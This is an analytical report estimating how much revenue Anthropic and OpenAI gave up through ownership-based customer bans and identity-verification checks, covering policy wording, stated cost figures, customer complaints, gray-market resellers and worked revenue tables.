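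Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed its own block the year before. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* more accurately calls it the first policy of its kind from a major American AI company. The ban took effect immediately and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to the Financial Times, as cited by The Decoder.

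### How the ownership test works

The prohibition in Anthropic's announcement covers organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a region where Anthropic does not permit its products. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

Direct ownership is easy to judge. If a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns 51 percent of a German engineering firm, the German firm may not use Claude. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a German company does not meet the threshold, which requires ownership of more than 50 percent. The parent's nationality depends on where it is headquartered, so a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing counts as Chinese.

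The example refers to "companies" in the plural, so a firm would seem to be disqualified if two unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30 percent of it, for a total of 60 percent, even though neither could outvote the other shareholders alone. Anthropic's announcement does not discuss such a case.

Indirect ownership is harder to measure because there are two ways to count it. Suppose a parent company in Beijing owns 80 percent of a holding company in Luxembourg. The holding company owns 70 percent of a business in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Dublin.

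One method multiplies the ownership percentages. The parent's share of the Singapore business is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, which is over the threshold. Its share of the Dublin firm is 0.56 × 0.6, or 33.6 percent, which is well under. The other method traces majority control through each company. The parent has a majority of the votes in the Luxembourg company, so it decides how that company votes in the Singapore business, and through the Singapore business it decides how the Dublin firm is run. By this method the parent controls all three companies.

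Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which method to use for the 50 percent example. The choice probably makes no difference for the Dublin firm, because the general prohibition depends on control, and Beijing has control at every link. Without the wording about control, a parent could avoid the rule by adding enough layers to dilute its share on paper.

Whether a firm that is 49 percent owned by a Chinese company can keep using Claude also depends on the control wording. If an American company owns the other 51 percent and appoints the board, the firm probably can. But if thousands of small investors hold the 51 percent and vote only two fifths of their shares at the annual meeting, their votes represent about 20 percent of the company. The Chinese shareholder then has about 71 percent of the votes cast and can choose the board by itself.

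A 49 percent shareholder might also have a contractual right to appoint the chief executive, which looks like control, or a veto over the budget, which is more doubtful because it only lets the shareholder block decisions. The announcement does not define control, so Anthropic has to judge these cases individually, and a firm unsure of its status may prefer a supplier that does not ask about ownership. Any sales Anthropic loses this way belong in C, the revenue from customers the rule was not aimed at.

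### How the rule reaches cloud customers

The ban also covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud company, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Google's cloud restricted where customers used Claude but not who owned them, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore complied as long as its staff stayed in Singapore.

Anthropic also needs the cloud company to ask who owns each customer, but the cloud company has little incentive to lose a client that may also be renting a lot of ordinary computing power.

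These customers could account for much of the lost revenue. Large companies often buy AI models from the cloud company that already runs their other software. In early 2024, TikTok was buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft at a rate of about $240 million a year. A single customer of that size would be enough to explain the cost that Anthropic later gave for its ban, though nothing published shows that Anthropic had one.

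### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave was that Chinese law can compel companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, to help the intelligence services. It also mentioned distillation and objected to Chinese companies using its models to compete globally with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

The 50 percent threshold is a convenient approximation, and the legal argument does not lead to that specific figure. A parent with a 40 percent stake might have enough access to a subsidiary's systems to pass on data when ordered to, while a Chinese furniture maker's wholly owned shop in Milan is unlikely to have much of military interest. The threshold excludes some harmless customers, but staff can apply it without investigating each one.

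The ban was also consistent with Anthropic's support for strong export controls, which it repeated in announcing the ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, especially after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an advanced model in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Export controls cost chipmakers sales in China, and it would have been awkward for Anthropic to demand them while selling its own product to Chinese groups through Singapore.

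State-backed hacking, sometimes mentioned alongside the ban, is a rather different problem. According to Zhou's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, the company concluded in September 2025 that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. An ownership rule works on registered companies with known shareholders, so it offers little protection against hackers who hide who they are.

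### Two statements of the cost

When the ban was announced, an Anthropic executive whom the Financial Times did not name gave the first estimate of its cost. Semafor quotes the executive as putting the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The executive also accepted that Anthropic would probably lose some business to competitors.

Almost six months later, on February 26, 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic "chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the department had designated as Chinese military companies.

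In ordinary English, "low hundreds of millions" suggests $100 million to $300 million, while "several hundred million" suggests at least $300 million and perhaps as much as $700 million. Both phrases could describe a loss of about $300 million, or the second could describe a loss several times as large as the first.

The executive and Amodei may not have meant the same customers. The executive was discussing a ban on majority-Chinese-owned companies. Amodei referred to party links, which is a vaguer category, and he might have included firms that Anthropic had cut off for other reasons. The simplest reading is still that he was describing the September ban in language chosen for an audience in Washington.

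Neither speaker said what period the loss covered. The executive was looking ahead, and people usually discuss a company's revenue by the year, so that figure is probably annual. Amodei used the past tense and could have meant a yearly amount, a run rate or a running total since September. The period matters because a ban that cost between $100 million and $300 million a year would have cost only about $33 million to $98 million in 2025, when it was in force for 119 days.

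The statements also did not make clear whether the figure was gross or net. The figure in the first statement was probably gross, because an executive commenting on the day of the ban could hardly have known how much spending would continue through workarounds or how much of the freed capacity Anthropic would sell to others.

It is also unclear whether the estimate used the customers' current bills or their expected ones. The choice matters because Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that a forecast for the following twelve months could have been several times the total of the previous twelve.

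The executive's figure is also uncertain because it may or may not include sales through cloud companies. If it covers only customers with accounts at Anthropic, the true cost would be higher, perhaps much higher. If it includes cloud customers, it may count the partners' share of the revenue as well as Anthropic's.

### The dispute behind the second figure

Amodei gave the figure in a statement about Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to drop the company, to compel it under the Defense Production Act, and to designate it a "supply chain risk". Amodei pointed out that the government had never before given an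 American company that label.

Anthropic therefore benefited from showing what it had given up. The label implied that the company was a danger to national security, and giving up Chinese revenue to protect it was about the best available evidence against that. Amodei put the lost revenue near the top of the statement, as an example of Anthropic defending America's lead "even when it is against the company's short-term interest".

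The figure may still be accurate, since a chief executive who invents a number in a signed public statement takes a considerable risk, particularly in a year when the company is preparing to sell shares. But Amodei had a reason to choose the largest figure he could defend, such as gross sales rather than net, or expected sales rather than current ones. The executive's incentives in September were more mixed, because a large number would have made the ban look principled, while a small one would have reassured investors.

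The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company said this could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. By its own account, Anthropic could therefore lose far more from its dispute with the American government than it had given up by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

### The loss in proportion to Anthropic's revenue

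The share of revenue that Anthropic gave up depends heavily on the date used, and its run rate has to be estimated for two of the most useful dates. Subtracting Tully's revenue figure for the first half of 2025 from Sacra's for the full year leaves about $3.4 billion for the second half, an annual pace of nearly $7 billion. The run rate ended the year at about $9 billion. In early September it was probably about $6 billion if growth was steady, but it could have been nearer $5 billion if sales jumped in the following weeks.

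A loss of $100 million to $300 million is 2 to 6 percent of $5 billion, or about 1.7 to 5 percent of $6 billion. Anthropic gave up a noticeable amount, but not enough to endanger the business.

The best guide to Anthropic's run rate in February 2026 is its first-quarter revenue, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at $4.8 billion, or about $19 billion a year. Amodei made his statement a little after the middle of the quarter, so $19 billion is a reasonable estimate. "Several hundred million", read as $300 million to $700 million, would be 1.6 to 3.7 percent of that.

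Growth then sped up further. Futurum and Fortune (2026) both give a run rate of $47 billion for May 2026, and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts it above $65 billion in July. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. Annualized, that is about $67 billion, barely above the July run rate, so most of the growth must have come early in the quarter or before it.

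The original $100 million to $300 million is less than half a percent of $67 billion, but that percentage understates the ban's later cost, because the banned customers' spending would presumably have grown too. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that it would have grown as fast as Anthropic's total revenue, keeping their share between 2 and 6 percent.

| Date | Annual pace of revenue | $100–300 million as a share | Yearly loss at a constant share |
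|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2025 | $5 billion (estimate) | 2–6% | $100–300 million |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1–3.3% | $180–540 million |
| Late February 2026 | $19 billion (estimate) | 0.5–1.6% | $380 million–$1.1 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2–0.6% | $940 million–$2.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 0.15–0.45% | $1.3–4.0 billion |

On this assumption, the ban cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars a year when it was introduced and billions a year by the autumn of 2026. Starting from $6 billion instead of $5 billion would lower the later figures in the last column by a sixth. The figures are slightly too low, however, because Anthropic's revenue after September 2025 already excludes most of the banned customers.

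The total revenue given up so far would be smaller than one would estimate from the latest yearly figure. Anthropic took in roughly $36 billion between the start of the ban and the end of September 2026, and 2 to 6 percent of that is about $700 million to $2.1 billion.

The table also helps reconcile the two statements. If the banned customers' share had stayed constant, the annual loss in late February would have been $380 million to $1.1 billion. "Several hundred million" fits the lower part of that range, so Amodei could have been using the same estimate as the unnamed executive, adjusted for growth.

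Amodei seems more likely to have meant an annual figure than a running total, though a running total is possible. Anthropic's sales between the ban and his statement came to perhaps $4.5 billion. If the company lost $300 million in that time, the banned customers would have accounted for just over 6 percent of what its sales would otherwise have been. That share is at the very top of the range from September.

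The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the share would have stayed constant. Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that adopted Claude for writing software, and large Chinese technology groups employ many programmers, so their share might have risen. But they could also use Chinese models, including some they made themselves, and a company such as Alibaba would have had a strong reason to move its staff to its own model. A fall in their share seems somewhat more likely than a rise, and would put the loss in the lower part of the range or below it.

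### Whether Anthropic had room for these customers

The loss would be smaller still if Anthropic had no spare computing capacity. The company does not seem to have published how much of its capacity was in use in September 2025, so the effect in the first few months is unknown.

Better evidence for 2026 suggests that Anthropic could have made room. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Augment lists a reported contract to rent computing power from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

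Anthropic spent about 48 cents on computing for each dollar of sales in the second quarter. At that rate, serving customers worth $300 million a year would take about $144 million of computing, less than 1 percent of the xAI contract. Serving the table's highest figure, $4.0 billion, would take about $1.9 billion, or 13 percent of the contract. That is a lot of computing, but a company signing contracts on this scale could probably obtain it. A shortage of capacity is therefore not a convincing reason to think the ban still cost Anthropic little revenue a year later.

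### What the prospectus discloses

An official figure for sales lost under the ownership rule would most likely be in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before its planned Nasdaq listing. Zhou's list of the filing's main points about China doesn't include one, and the published accounts of the company's finances by Tully and Kahn don't appear to either. The filing is long, so it could still contain a figure that nobody has reported.

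There are ordinary reasons why the company might not report this lost revenue to investors. A company generally has to tell investors about matters large enough to affect their decisions, and $300 million a year is small beside quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. The larger, constant-share estimate might be large enough, but accounting rules do not require a company to estimate sales that never happened.

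Anthropic's audience had also changed. In February it was trying to persuade the government and the public that it put national security ahead of money, and in October it was trying to sell shares to investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic had little reason to draw attention to customers it had turned away.

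Anthropic tells investors that it may put other aims ahead of profit. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives its directors a stronger legal basis than most directors have for refusing profitable customers. Shareholders who buy in at the listing therefore have fair warning that the directors might refuse more.

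### The policy of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, Russian news outlets and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. The reports concerned a policy update that took effect the next day. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced the changes on October 8 as a yearly revision meant mostly to clarify existing rules.

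Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2026) sets out how people may use Claude and leaves who may use it to the separate Supported Regions Policy. The *Usage Policy* applies to people who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and to users of other companies' products that include Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may slow down, limit, suspend or end the person's access.

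Anthropic also presented the changes to the Supported Regions Policy as a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November version with the one from May and found the same list of countries in both. Under the policy, as Meduza describes it, Anthropic refuses three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in such a region, along with their employees, even when the employees are somewhere else;
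- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

The wording differs in one respect from the September 2025 announcement, whose 50 percent example counted only shares held by companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the current policy as covering any entity majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region. If a founder living in Shenzhen personally owned 70 percent of a Singapore start-up, Anthropic would have had to rely on the general wording about control to refuse the company in 2025. The newer wording covers this case explicitly. Since Meduza found no change between May and November, Anthropic may have made this addition before the update that attracted attention.

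The current wording also settles part of the 49 percent case. Either majority ownership or control is now enough to make a firm ineligible, so a firm that a Chinese shareholder controls with a minority stake is excluded. What counts as control is still a matter of judgement.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant gave a different explanation in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), reporting that Anthropic had linked the stricter rules to its share sale and the need to clear its revenue of customers who were breaking the regional policy. This motive is plausible, since a company about to list its shares would not want to find that some of its sales broke its own rules. But Meduza and EconoTimes do not report it, and Anthropic's announcement gives Claude's new capabilities, customers' feedback and recent patterns of misuse as the reasons for the year's changes.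 Kommersant also called the majority-control test the key change, although Anthropic had introduced it fourteen months earlier.

A clarification alone should have little effect on revenue, because the customers it describes were already ineligible. Stricter enforcement could have a larger effect, because any Chinese-owned firm that had kept its account unnoticed since September 2025 was still paying Anthropic, and those payments would stop once Anthropic discovered its ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that in the days around November 12, some users with Chinese passports said they had lost their accounts after identity checks, while others passed the same checks and kept theirs.

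## Restriction by identity: document checks for advanced models

The Claude accounts that closed in November 2026 closed after identity checks. Unlike a developer that bans a group of buyers and expects to lose their business, a developer that asks for identity documents expects to keep almost everyone. It therefore loses a sale it wanted when an eligible customer fails the check or refuses to take it. In the formula for revenue forgone, these sales belong in C, the sales lost from customers the rule was not aimed at.

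### OpenAI's Verified Organization scheme

OpenAI introduced Verified Organization in April 2025. An organisation here is an API account, which may belong to a large company or to one person. Someone has to verify it with a government-issued ID before it can use certain models and features. According to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025), the ID had to come from a country where OpenAI supports its API, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organisations would not be eligible. Organisations that did not verify kept access to the models they already had, and OpenAI said it might later open the restricted models to everyone.

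OpenAI's stated reason was that a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies. Singh suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to stop others from copying its models. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek took large amounts of data through the API in late 2024. The 90-day limit would hinder distillation, since verifying fifty accounts at once would require fifty different government IDs.

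The verification requirement covered a rather odd mix of models and features. Organisations had to verify to stream answers from o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which means receiving them piece by piece as the model writes. OpenAI's help page, as a user quoted it in the forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, also required verification for reasoning summaries from o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. A user replying to Denis_Pronto in *O3 model fails to work and requires verification* said the requirement also covered OpenAI's image model. An error message in *Need help with verification to access GPT-5 via an API* shows that streaming again required verification with GPT-5. A user in *Why do some models require verification?* could access the later gpt-5.2-pro but not gpt-5, and asked OpenAI to explain.

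Because of these details, OpenAI could keep some sales to unverified customers, often on the same model. An unverified company that summarises contracts overnight can use GPT-5 without streaming and loses nothing by waiting for the full answer, but a company that runs a customer-service chatbot has a problem, because its users would see an empty screen until the model finished. Switching off streaming was not a reliable workaround, though. One user in an OpenAI forum thread about the restriction reported still getting the same error.

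In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI's support staff explained that an organisation could get access to o3 and o4-mini either by verifying or by belonging to a "trust group". These groups consisted mostly of customers in Tiers 4 and 5, OpenAI's highest usage tiers, who also met conditions such as a mature account and a good billing record. An organisation that had triggered what OpenAI called an integrity flag would fail verification even if its ID was genuine, and some Tier 5 customers did fail. Staff could make exceptions in rare cases, but customers could not retry by themselves.

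The 90-day limit also affected honest customers. One developer in the same thread used an ID to verify a personal account and then could not verify a business account that was older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff advised trying another ID or waiting 90 days, so a sole owner with only one accepted document would have had to wait.

OpenAI's current rules are broader and in some ways stricter. Depending on the product, OpenAI may ask for business verification, identity verification or both. The business check can require official company documents, a tax or registration number and a description of what the organisation does. An individual can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. The rules don't mention becoming eligible again after 90 days. OpenAI does not override results manually or give details of a decision, and whether a customer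 can retry or appeal depends on the product. Customers who fail keep their existing access. The rules no longer list the models concerned, so a customer may not learn that a model needs verification until they try to use it.

### Complaints from paying customers

In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L (2025) describes passing the document check on August 8, 2025 and then being refused access without a reason or a second attempt. Mike L reports being an American citizen in California and a customer in OpenAI's highest tier, and switching to competitors to keep projects going. If this account is accurate, OpenAI lost business from a customer whom none of its location rules excluded.

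Others could not complete the process. In the Tier 5 thread, one customer's phone had a broken camera, and the session expired before the customer could finish. Another complained that the system kept rejecting a valid ID because its owner had aged in the twelve years since the photograph. OpenAI's staff later told one complainant that the company had approved the organisation on August 11. At least some of these refusals were therefore temporary, though OpenAI still lost the sales it would have made in the meantime.

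Some customers went without the newer models rather than verify their identity. One user in the GPT-5 streaming thread, who paid for both a ChatGPT subscription and API access, argued that a bank had already verified their identity. Another told others in the thread to wait for Google's Gemini 3, which they expected to need no ID check.

These complaints are good evidence that OpenAI lost some sales, but they are a very poor guide to how many, because customers who verify in three minutes rarely write about it. A list of related threads in *3 posts were split to a new topic* shows 10,210 views for the streaming thread by November 2025 and 7,767 for one about failed verification. However, one frustrated developer may account for several views, and many readers probably solved their problem and kept paying.

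### Anthropic's checks on Claude users

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported on April 17. An outside firm, Persona Identities, runs the checks and also handles OpenAI's. Users photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie so that Persona can confirm the document is theirs.

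Anthropic describes the triggers only in general terms. A user may be asked to verify their identity when trying to use "certain capabilities", during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. EconoTimes adds that using the service from an unsupported region or reselling access without authorisation can also lead to a check. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* noted at the start that Anthropic had not indicated what share of users would face a check.

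Anthropic's document check is more lenient than OpenAI's. It accepts IDs from most countries, allows several attempts and offers a form for people who use them up. But the possible penalty is heavier, because a Claude user may lose the whole account if the check turns up a violation, while a customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps access to the old models. An apparently earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18 among the reasons for a ban after verification. The other version refers more generally to violations of Anthropic's usage policy or terms of service.

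Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its section on verification, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, covers images of a user's ID, the information printed on it, photos or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of a face. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the Developer Platform, where customers buy API access.

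Business and API customers can still face a check. Anthropic's help page now asks organisations to have their legal name, address and registration number ready, and a photo ID for the person acting on their behalf. The commercial terms already oblige these customers to cooperate. The privacy policy for individuals does not govern the data they hand over.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the July change applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). For those users, a check could save revenue, because Anthropic might otherwise close their accounts. However, the policy allows checks "in certain circumstances" and the help page mentions routine ones, so Aciman seems to have described only some of the checks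 Anthropic may run.

Legal pressure may also explain some of the checks. The Miami Herald describes the policy as one effect of new state and national laws that require technology platforms to verify users' ages. Where a law requires the check, the developer did not choose to lose the customers who abandon it.

### Accounts closed after a check

In late October 2026, users with Russian passports began reporting that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded their documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. One came from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used Claude for work and whose subscription Anthropic had charged two days before the closure. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences, and one published a message in which Anthropic's security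 team cited "a large number of signals" of violations without naming any.

Nobody has confirmed why these accounts closed. Anthropic's published policy restricts people by where they are and which company they belong to, and does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and could not establish that the security message was authentic. Users told Meduza that the closures affected people living outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. Anthropic may therefore have treated a Russian passport as a sign that someone lived in Russia, but that is a guess from a handful of cases. Some of the users may also have broken a rule they did not mention.

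The November reports, which involved Chinese passports, were just as inconsistent. One subscriber said they passed a check on October 31 but lost their account after a second review on November 12, EconoTimes reported. Another user said Anthropic accepted their passport but later withdrew access. Several people who had paid for access for a year or more received new verification prompts on November 11. Some could not change the type of document they had selected, and others said the support pages kept leading them back to where they started. By November 12, Anthropic had not published the number of checks or account closures.

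If the subscriber in New Zealand didn't work for a Russian company or break any other rule, Anthropic turned away an eligible customer, and the lost subscription belongs in C. A user in Moscow behind a VPN would belong in B, with the customers the restriction was meant to exclude. The reports don't include enough detail to sort the closed accounts into B and C.

### The privacy objection

Many people with nothing to hide from the developer still refuse a check because they object to giving a passport and a face scan to a company they did not choose, for a product that required neither the day before. If the scan leaks, they cannot change their face as they could a password. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, points out that facial geometry may count as biometric information under American state privacy laws. Mike L made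 a related argument against OpenAI, that California's privacy law lets a company collect only the personal data it needs and that a passport goes beyond this.

Some objections concern Persona itself. *Official* (2026), a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, notes that the chat service Discord dropped Persona after a user backlash and a reported data exposure in February 2026. Critics also dislike the firm's connection to Peter Thiel, whose venture fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, has replied that Thiel has no board seat and no role in running the company.

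Anthropic responds mostly by describing how it limits the use of the data. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic's staff view them on Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic does not copy the images, train models on them or share them for marketing. It also says it asks for the minimum information needed. The apparently earlier version of its help page allowed Persona to use the data to improve Persona's own fraud prevention, and the other version omits that wording.

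These assurances address the suspicion that Anthropic wants the data for something else. They are less reassuring to someone who fears a data breach at Persona, since the images must still be stored somewhere and Mobile ID World found no specific deadline for Persona to delete them. OpenAI has justified its verification scheme as a way to prevent unsafe use, which explains why it wants some check but not why streaming in particular should require one. A user in the thread about which models need verification suspected that OpenAI wanted to be able to ban individuals permanently. That may well be right, and it would be a legitimate aim against repeat offenders.

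Privacy is sometimes only part of a customer's reason for leaving. In an online discussion of Anthropic's help page, a subscriber outside the United States wrote that an identity check through an American firm would probably make them stop using Claude. But the same person already thought Claude was becoming worse value because they had concluded that American restrictions would keep its newest models out of reach. Counting the whole subscription as revenue lost to the identity check would exaggerate the loss.

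### How large the loss could be

A search found no figure from OpenAI or Anthropic for sales lost to identity checks. An invented example shows how the calculation works.

Suppose a developer would sell $1 billion a year of its advanced models if it asked for no documents, and that a document check loses it 4 percent of those sales, or $40 million, through refusals and abandonment. If customers spend half of that amount on the developer's other models, which need no check, the developer forgoes $20 million. The 4 percent and the half are guesses, and the table shows the results for other values.

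| Share of sales lost at the check | None recovered | Half recovered | Three quarters recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 4 percent | $40 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 10 percent | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

Banks have checked identity documents for much longer than AI developers, but their abandonment rates would be an unreliable source for the first column. Someone opening a bank account expects to show a passport and would have to do so at the next bank too, whereas a developer who dislikes OpenAI's check may find a rival that doesn't require one. That would make abandonment higher for AI. But an API customer may have already built a product on the model, while a bank's applicant is usually new and has little to lose by giving up, which would make abandonment lower for AI. One successful check also covers a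 whole organisation, however much it spends.

The biggest difference is that an abandonment rate counts people, while a developer's revenue is spread very unevenly among customers. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. If a check drove away a tenth of the small customers and none of the large ones, Anthropic would lose 2.6 percent of its revenue. For Anthropic to lose 4 percent that way, the check would have to drive away about 15 percent of the small customers, which seems unlikely when only some users see a prompt. A loss of 1 or 2 percent of the sales subject to a check is more plausible, though the Tier 5 complaints show that OpenAI's larger customers can fail the check too.

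By the same figures, an average small customer is worth roughly $230 a year to Anthropic, so losing 100,000 of them for a year would cost it about $23 million.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives some idea of how often the company closes accounts by mistake. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. At $230 a year each, the restored accounts would be worth less than $10 million a year even if they all belonged to average customers, and Anthropic lost only the revenue from the time they were closed. These totals cover bans for every reason, and identity checks existed for less than half of the period. The number of reversals also leaves out eligible customers who never appealed. However, applying the success rate of appeals to all 11.4 million bans would greatly overstate the number of mistakes, because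 people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

Unlike a simple ban, an identity check also costs money to run. The developer pays for each check and for staff to handle failures and appeals, which reduces profit but not revenue. Suppose the developer in the example checks a million customers at $2 each, and one in twenty needs help that costs $20. The checks and help cost $3 million in total. At a gross margin of 50 percent, the $20 million of lost sales would have brought in $10 million of gross profit, so the scheme reduces profit by $13 million.

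The closest thing to an official figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which estimated that customers whose use violated its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This range doesn't measure the revenue lost to identity checks, because it leaves out honest customers who refuse them and may include people who break rules unrelated to identity or location. But it does lend some support to Kommersant's report that Anthropic wanted to stop relying on revenue from such customers before selling shares. If document checks become one of the main ways of finding rule-breakers, Anthropic could lose far more revenue from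 removing them than from unintentionally driving away honest customers.

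## Sales that continued and customers who went elsewhere

When a developer bans a group of customers, some find another way to buy its models (leakage) and others switch to a different supplier (diversion). Leakage reduces the revenue the developer loses. Diversion does not change that loss, but it makes the restriction less effective. The two are easy to confuse because a banned company gets a capable AI model either way.

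Suppose a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore was spending $1 million a year on Claude when Anthropic introduced its ownership rule. If the studio keeps buying Claude through an account in someone else's name and Anthropic still receives $1 million, the rule has cost Anthropic nothing. If the studio switches to a Chinese model or gives up AI altogether, Anthropic loses the whole $1 million, though a studio that switches loses very little if the new model is nearly as good.

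The rule can still serve some of its aims when customers switch to another company's model. Anthropic also feared that customers would copy its models, and a studio that has switched can no longer copy Claude.

### Chinese companies that kept using Claude

In early July 2026, ten months after the ban, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. People familiar with the matter said that Ant Financial, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to Ant's Singapore entity. ByteDance did not provide access itself, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. But five ByteDance employees said the company had introduced a scheme that year that let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions.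 Free Press Journal adds that other companies bought Claude through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on Microsoft's cloud.

These arrangements reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. A company that tried one therefore risked little more than losing its account, and Anthropic had to do most of the work of detecting them itself.

Resellers serve customers in China who have no foreign subsidiary by gathering Claude accounts abroad and charging for their use. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants were in this business. The building is probably not typical, because Haidian is a hub for universities and technology companies. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent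 blockage* (2026) repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide. There seems to be no published total for what resellers pay Anthropic.

In July 2026 Alibaba barred its employees from Claude Code, so some of them were evidently using Claude too. The ban followed reports that the program contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese AI lab. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar called the code an experiment from March against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Any sales Anthropic lost this way were partly Alibaba's decision, but Alibaba might not have made it if Anthropic had not been trying to detect users like its staff.

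Anthropic already required some users to verify their identity and blocked payments from Chinese banks. By July it was also looking harder for signs that an account's users were in China and targeting services that relay requests from China through accounts abroad. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying it works with partners to find and ban offending accounts. Those partners presumably include the cloud companies. The resellers responded with more complex corporate arrangements, and IANS reported in October that their trade was growing.

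### Leakage and the stated cost of the ban

The Anthropic executive estimated that the ban cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure was probably gross, in which case it overstates the loss by whatever the banned customers kept paying Anthropic through other routes.

| Share of the spending that still reaches Anthropic | Yearly loss if the customers would have spent $100 million | Yearly loss if they would have spent $300 million |
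|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $300 million |
| 25 percent | $75 million | $225 million |
| 50 percent | $50 million | $150 million |
| 75 percent | $25 million | $75 million |

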